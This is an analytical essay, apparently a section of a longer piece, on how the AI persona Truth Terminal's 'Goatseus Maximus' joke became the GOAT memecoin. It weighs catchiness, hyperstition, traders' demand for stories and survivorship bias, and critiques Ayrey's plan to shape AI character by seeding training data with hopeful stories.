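Ayrey also thinks that most new ideas are recombinations of old ones, and that nothing can recombine ideas as well as a language model. The Goatse Gospel, for example, combines a shock picture with Gnosticism. Someone who knows 1,000 ideas could pair them in 499,500 ways and group them in threes in about 166 million ways. Spending one minute on each pair would take nearly a year without sleep. A company running many copies of a model could write up all the pairs in a fraction of that time.

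Most of the results would be worthless, so someone still has to find the good ones. Ayrey told Agnew that models help with this too. He said that he and Claude had worked through "all the bad ideas" about AI safety and quickly reached better ones. But a joke spreads among people only if they like it, and people still read at the same speed as before.

The Goatse Gospel did not spread widely before it had a coin, which suggests that catchiness alone was not enough. Ayrey published his mock paper 173 days before GOAT appeared, and Truth Terminal had been posting about Goatse since July, with a famous investor replying. One of its July posts mentioned Andreessen and the "goatse singularity", and Know Your Meme counted about 400 likes on it three months later. A small group clearly enjoyed the joke, but few other people took it up. GOAT, by contrast, had about 20,000 holders within a week or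 so.

A little arithmetic from the study of epidemics shows how both things can be true of the same joke. Suppose 100 people repeat it and each inspires an average of 0.8 others to do so. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total comes to

100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 people

If a coin gives people a reason to repeat the joke slightly more often, and the average rises to 1.2, the twentieth round alone adds about 3,800 people. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly catchy joke can stay small for months and take off after a modest change in incentives. In a post that Blockworks quotes, Ayrey wrote that the coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide".

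It is also unclear how much of the idea's catchiness came from AI. People had been spreading Goatse for two decades before Claude wrote about it. Fartcoin later outdid GOAT without a religion, which suggests that a crude, silly name mattered more to buyers than the scripture.

### Ayrey's remedy

If machine-written ideas are contagious, harmful ones could spread too. Ayrey's answer is a "memetic theory of alignment". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, or in line with human values. He thinks the big AI companies rely too much on control. He would prefer many AI characters with good values in circulation to balance the bad ones, so that a single bad actor would be less likely to ruin everything.

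Ayrey's company, Upward Spiral, is trying to put this into practice. A community would collect texts that express its values, add to them in conversation with AI models, and train its own model on the results. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that an indigenous group could build a model from its stories and oral traditions, or the people of a region could build one to help look after their land. Researchers at the company were also prompting models to write about futures in which AI doesn't wreck the planet or kill people. Ayrey hopes other companies' models will be trained on these stories too. He told Agnew that he wanted to "spam future data sets" with hopeful text, and that several trillion tokens of it might make smaller models inherently better.

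*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes a similar plan and explains why it might work. A language model can play the types of characters in its training text, so adding stories about kind AIs should make it more likely to play one.

The text would have to total three trillion tokens, which is a fifth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 and about as much as 22 million novels. Models would have to write nearly all of it.

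Truth Terminal offers only mixed support for the plan. Ayrey's 500 megabytes were tiny compared with Llama's original training text, but they were enough to make the model write like an edgelord. Hopeful stories might improve the character that most users meet, but anyone who can download the model could undo that improvement about as easily as Ayrey changed Llama.

The plan to balance bad characters with good ones in public has a similar problem. Ayrey recalls that X was full of people repeating the same "happy clappy" messages when Truth Terminal arrived, and he credits the bot's success to novelty. If he is right, many wholesome machine-written posts could make the next rude account stand out even more.

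Ayrey could reply that he wants variety, not uniform niceness. Some of the people Shanahan and Singler discuss would agree, because they suspect that a model trained only on saintly characters would be less capable and might even flip into the opposite character. They call this flip the Waluigi effect, after a villain in the Mario games. On this view, including a few tricksters in the training data makes a model easier to steer towards kindness. But the more variety Ayrey allows, the harder it is to say which characters are benign. Upward Spiral leaves that decision to its customers, some of whom may have bad values.

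The main result so far is Ayrey's report that Truth Terminal had become "sweet" in many of its conversations and kept offering to give him all its memecoin money. This is an operator's account of one model, and it doesn't test whether good characters protect the public from bad ones.

### A prophecy that came true

The word "hyperstition" comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at Warwick University in England active from about 1993 to 2003. The philosophers Sadie Plant and Nick Land founded it. Shanahan and Singler quote the group's website, which defines a hyperstition as an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", a "fictional quantity functional as a time-traveling device", a "coincidence intensifier" and a "call to the Old Ones".

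The Old Ones are monstrous gods from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and that part is mostly there for atmosphere. The other parts can be read fairly plainly to mean that a story about the future changes what people do now, and that people who take it seriously start noticing coincidences that seem to confirm it.

Land later defined hyperstition more clearly, as a positive feedback loop that includes culture as a component. Unlike a superstition, which is merely a false belief, a hyperstition helps bring about what it describes. Land thought capitalist economies were especially prone to this because they depend on confidence. For example, a false rumor that a bank is about to fail can start a bank run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank does fail.

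Shanahan and Singler call GOAT "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition", and the events of 10 October fit the term. Truth Terminal promised to write Goatseus Maximus into existence, a reader made the coin, and the price rose after Truth Terminal endorsed it. The higher price then seemed to confirm the AI's prophecy and made the story more impressive to repeat, since the coin was now worth $150 million, and soon $300 million. Some people who heard the story bought the coin, which pushed the price up again.

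The model had prophesied a new species of Goatse, but people got a token with the same name. Traders still treated the prophecy as fulfilled, and those who already owned the token had a financial reason to say so.

Traders took up only the token, and most of Truth Terminal's other plans came to nothing. In July, the Daily Dot quoted a Backrooms conversation in which Truth Terminal listed seven goals, including an "existential hope lab" and planting forests.

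A more basic objection is that any successful promotion fits the description. A company announces a product that doesn't exist yet, customers order it, and their money pays for the factory. *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, a paper by the makers of Zerebro, presents the rise of their coin as hyperstition, but the methods it describes are "strategically crafted memes" and an appeal to herd behavior, which would suit an ordinary advertising campaign. If people call every success hyperstition and never mention the failures, no evidence could count against the idea.

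Defenders of the idea can answer that it means something narrower. An advertisement may sell more soap, but the soap would exist and wash just as well if nobody believed the advertisement. GOAT existed only because someone acted on a sentence about it, and it had almost no value apart from the story. The fall in its price after the typo is decent evidence that belief in the story had helped support it.

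This answer distinguishes GOAT from soap but not from other memecoins, since nearly all of them depend on belief. It also doesn't explain why this story started a feedback loop when thousands of others didn't.

Many people around the project also knew the theory of hyperstition already, and the episode looks like an illustration of it partly because some of the people involved were acting it out. In March 2024, before Truth Terminal existed, Shanahan talked to Claude about hyperstition and then invited it to "manifest the form you ultimately want to take". Ayrey uses "hyperstition" as a verb. A model trained on text from this circle was quite likely to write about manifesting things, and the traders who told it to "keep manifesting" were playing along.

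Shanahan and Singler describe an earlier case from the 2016 US presidential campaign, when some of Donald Trump's online supporters claimed to be using "meme magic" to get him elected. They linked the cartoon character Pepe the Frog to Kek, an ancient Egyptian god of darkness. Egil Asprem, a scholar of esotericism, concluded that the magic was a veneer and that the tactics were "textbook information warfare". Much of the talk about GOAT could similarly be described as marketing with a veneer of magic.

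### Traders in need of a story

Memecoin traders compete for new jokes and for attention, and by late 2024 both were scarce. Traders had already made coins out of nearly every well-known meme. When a cartoon dog called Chill Guy became popular that November, they immediately made coins out of it, and the artist threatened to sue. The same month, pump.fun suspended its live video service because people were performing dangerous stunts to attract attention to their coins.

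Truth Terminal supplied new material every day, posting odd names and phrases to an audience that already included traders. It also answered some of the people who tagged it, so a coin's owners could get free publicity by starting a conversation. Nobody is known to have objected to the use of "Goatseus Maximus", whereas the artist behind Chill Guy objected to the use of that character.

If this explanation is right, traders should have taken whatever would make a good coin, ignored the rest, come back for more, and then lost interest, which is roughly what they did. The gospel was public for months without becoming a successful coin, but someone turned Goatseus Maximus into one within about an hour of its first appearance. Traders then searched the Backrooms logs for other names, made thousands of coins in Truth Terminal's honor, and later moved on to other AI projects.

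Ayrey told Agnew that in this market "you find novelty, tokenize it, and speculate on it". In a post soon after the launch, he compared the traders' arrival to a cruise ship unloading 50,000 passengers in a town of 300. Blockworks wrote that AI was attracting a lot of attention but not enough money, and that memecoins "turn attention into money".

Traders' daily demand for new stories made it likely that someone would turn one of Truth Terminal's posts into a coin. But it doesn't explain why GOAT did so much better than the 10,000 or so other coins that people were making on pump.fun each day.

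The idea may have spread partly because GOAT seemed to have no human insider. Memecoin buyers have good reason to fear insiders. Two months after GOAT's launch, a Fortune headline described the HAWK coin as a "one-day pump and dump" by crypto insiders. Truth Terminal looked like a safer promoter because it couldn't secretly buy tokens or tip off friends. Blockworks saw "a certain level of authenticity" in how GOAT emerged, and contrasted it with the many memecoins that rely on insiders and paid influencers.

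The reassurance was only partly justified. Ayrey approved the posts and owned some GOAT, and nobody knows how much the coin's creator bought. Blockworks pointed out that Ayrey was guiding the account, but added that the average person didn't really care. The fall in price after the typo suggests that some traders cared a great deal. They may have valued the lack of an insider or simply the novelty of a machine author. The fall is consistent with either motive, because a human writer would have removed both attractions.

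Of the three explanations, traders' need for stories fits the timing best. The joke had been around for half a year but reached a mass audience only when people could make money from it. Its catchiness mostly helps explain the earlier period, when a few hundred enthusiasts kept it going without making money from it. Hyperstition fairly describes the feedback between price and story once buying had begun, but it does little to explain why people started buying.

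### What people actually copied

So far "the idea" has stood for several different things, and people could copy one of them without knowing the others.

| What people copied | Who copied it | What they had to know |
|---|---|---|
| The religion | Backrooms fans and a few crypto writers | What Goatse was, and why scripture about it was funny |
| The name Goatseus Maximus | The coin's creator and the first buyers | That Truth Terminal had just made it up |
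| The ticker GOAT | Later traders | That the price was rising |
| The tale of the AI millionaire | Reporters, social media users and academics | Almost nothing about Goatse or crypto |

The religion required the most of people and seems to have spread the least. One of the more enthusiastic people to spread it was a writer at Delphi Digital, who described the coin in mystical terms as "a creation from the far side of the singularity". The writer said the Backrooms texts were so haunting that "something changes inside you forever", but was also promoting the coin to investors, telling them it was "not like the rest".

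The story that Truth Terminal had become a millionaire spread much more easily than earlier news about it. According to Know Your Meme, a July thread about Andreessen's grant by the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had just over 1,000 likes after three months. The same account's 18 October thread saying that Truth Terminal had become a millionaire reached 1,000 likes in less than a day. The comparison is rough, because the July thread may also have collected most of its likes on the first day, and the account may have gained followers in between. Still, Truth Terminal's post endorsing GOAT had only about 210 likes after six days.

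The story also spread despite some large copying errors. Know Your Meme, summarizing a Reddit post, reports that the wallet's "61 tokens of GOAT" had passed $1 million in value. At that week's prices, 61 GOAT would have been worth tens of dollars. The wallet held 1.9 million GOAT, and 61 was probably the number of different kinds of token in it.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), an academic paper, states that someone gave the agent a wallet containing GOAT and that the agent raised its value to over $1 million by promoting it. The large gift of GOAT actually arrived at least a day after the agent's endorsement. The paper's account also omits the religion, Ayrey and the token's anonymous creator. These mistakes don't affect the part people wanted to repeat, which was that a machine had got rich.

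### Fans or gamblers?

Every buyer of GOAT helped spread the ticker, but it is less clear how many cared about the joke and how many were only betting that other people would buy.

Buyers' posts are the most obvious evidence, but they are hard to interpret. A buyer might post Goatse scripture for fun or to persuade others to buy the coin. Posts from people who owned no GOAT or had already sold it would be more informative.

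How long buyers held the coin would be better evidence, and anyone could work this out for blockchain wallets because the trades are public. Suppose 90 of every 100 buyers are gamblers, and half of those still holding the coin sell every two days. The other ten are fans, and half of those still holding sell every 100 days. After a month, almost all the gamblers would have sold, but about eight of the fans would still hold the coin. The number of holders would therefore fall steeply and then level off at roughly the number of fans.

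Nobody seems to have published such a graph for GOAT. It would need careful reading, because people who have lost nearly everything often don't bother to sell. People who kept their coins while the price was high are more likely to have been fans, though some were probably gamblers waiting for a higher price.

The third kind of evidence is interest in Truth Terminal after GOAT's price fell. The account's following more than doubled in the year after late October 2024, while GOAT lost most of its value. So some people evidently liked the account for reasons other than the coin, though many of the new followers may have arrived during the November peak and never unfollowed it.

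The evidence about individual buyers mostly suggests they were gambling. Arthur Hayes bought as soon as he heard the story, without much research. One of the most successful early buyers sold more than a third of their coins within four days. By mid-December, traders were pouring money into Fartcoin while GOAT's price fell. These are only a few cases, and people who make a lot of money are more likely to make the news than people who bought $20 of GOAT because they found it funny.

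Very few people seem to have believed in the religion. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) describes a different AI-generated religion that also had a crypto token. Some of its followers claimed to have discovered "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" living inside language models. The coverage of GOAT describes many traders and people enjoying a joke, but no group with sincere beliefs of this sort.

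### One winner among millions

All these explanations start from a coin that succeeded, which makes them look better than they are. By November 2024 people had made more than 3 million coins on pump.fun. Suppose that success was pure luck and each coin had a one-in-a-million chance of reaching $1 billion. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 95 percent

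Writers would then look back at the winner and credit its success to a catchy name, a good story and excited fans, though many of the coins that failed would have had these too. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons from the winners without looking at those who tried the same thing and failed.

GOAT's success probably wasn't pure luck, because Truth Terminal also inspired Fartcoin. If people made 5,000 coins in Truth Terminal's honor (Pirate Wires gives the number only as "thousands"), two successes would be a rate of one in 2,500, far better than one in a million. But the two successes weren't independent, so the second is poor evidence about machine-written ideas in general.

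To learn how often machine-written jokes spread, a researcher would need to include the failures. The Backrooms produced about 9,000 conversations. One led to a billion-dollar coin and another to SCOOP, but most of the others have probably had very few readers. In a fair test, the researcher would post random samples of machine-written and human-written jokes from similar accounts, without saying which were which, and count how often people repeated them. The test would have to be very large. If none of 3,000 machine-written jokes took off, the researcher could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate was below about one in 1,000.

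Ayrey could accept all of this. He said he was studying the "tail risks" of endless idea generation, meaning rare but extreme outcomes, which can happen even if the typical idea fails. But a text can't spread until somebody reads it, and one person would need more than 8,000 hours to read a million texts at 30 seconds each. In the weeks after GOAT appeared, a crowd of traders was reading such texts for free, looking for the next coin.
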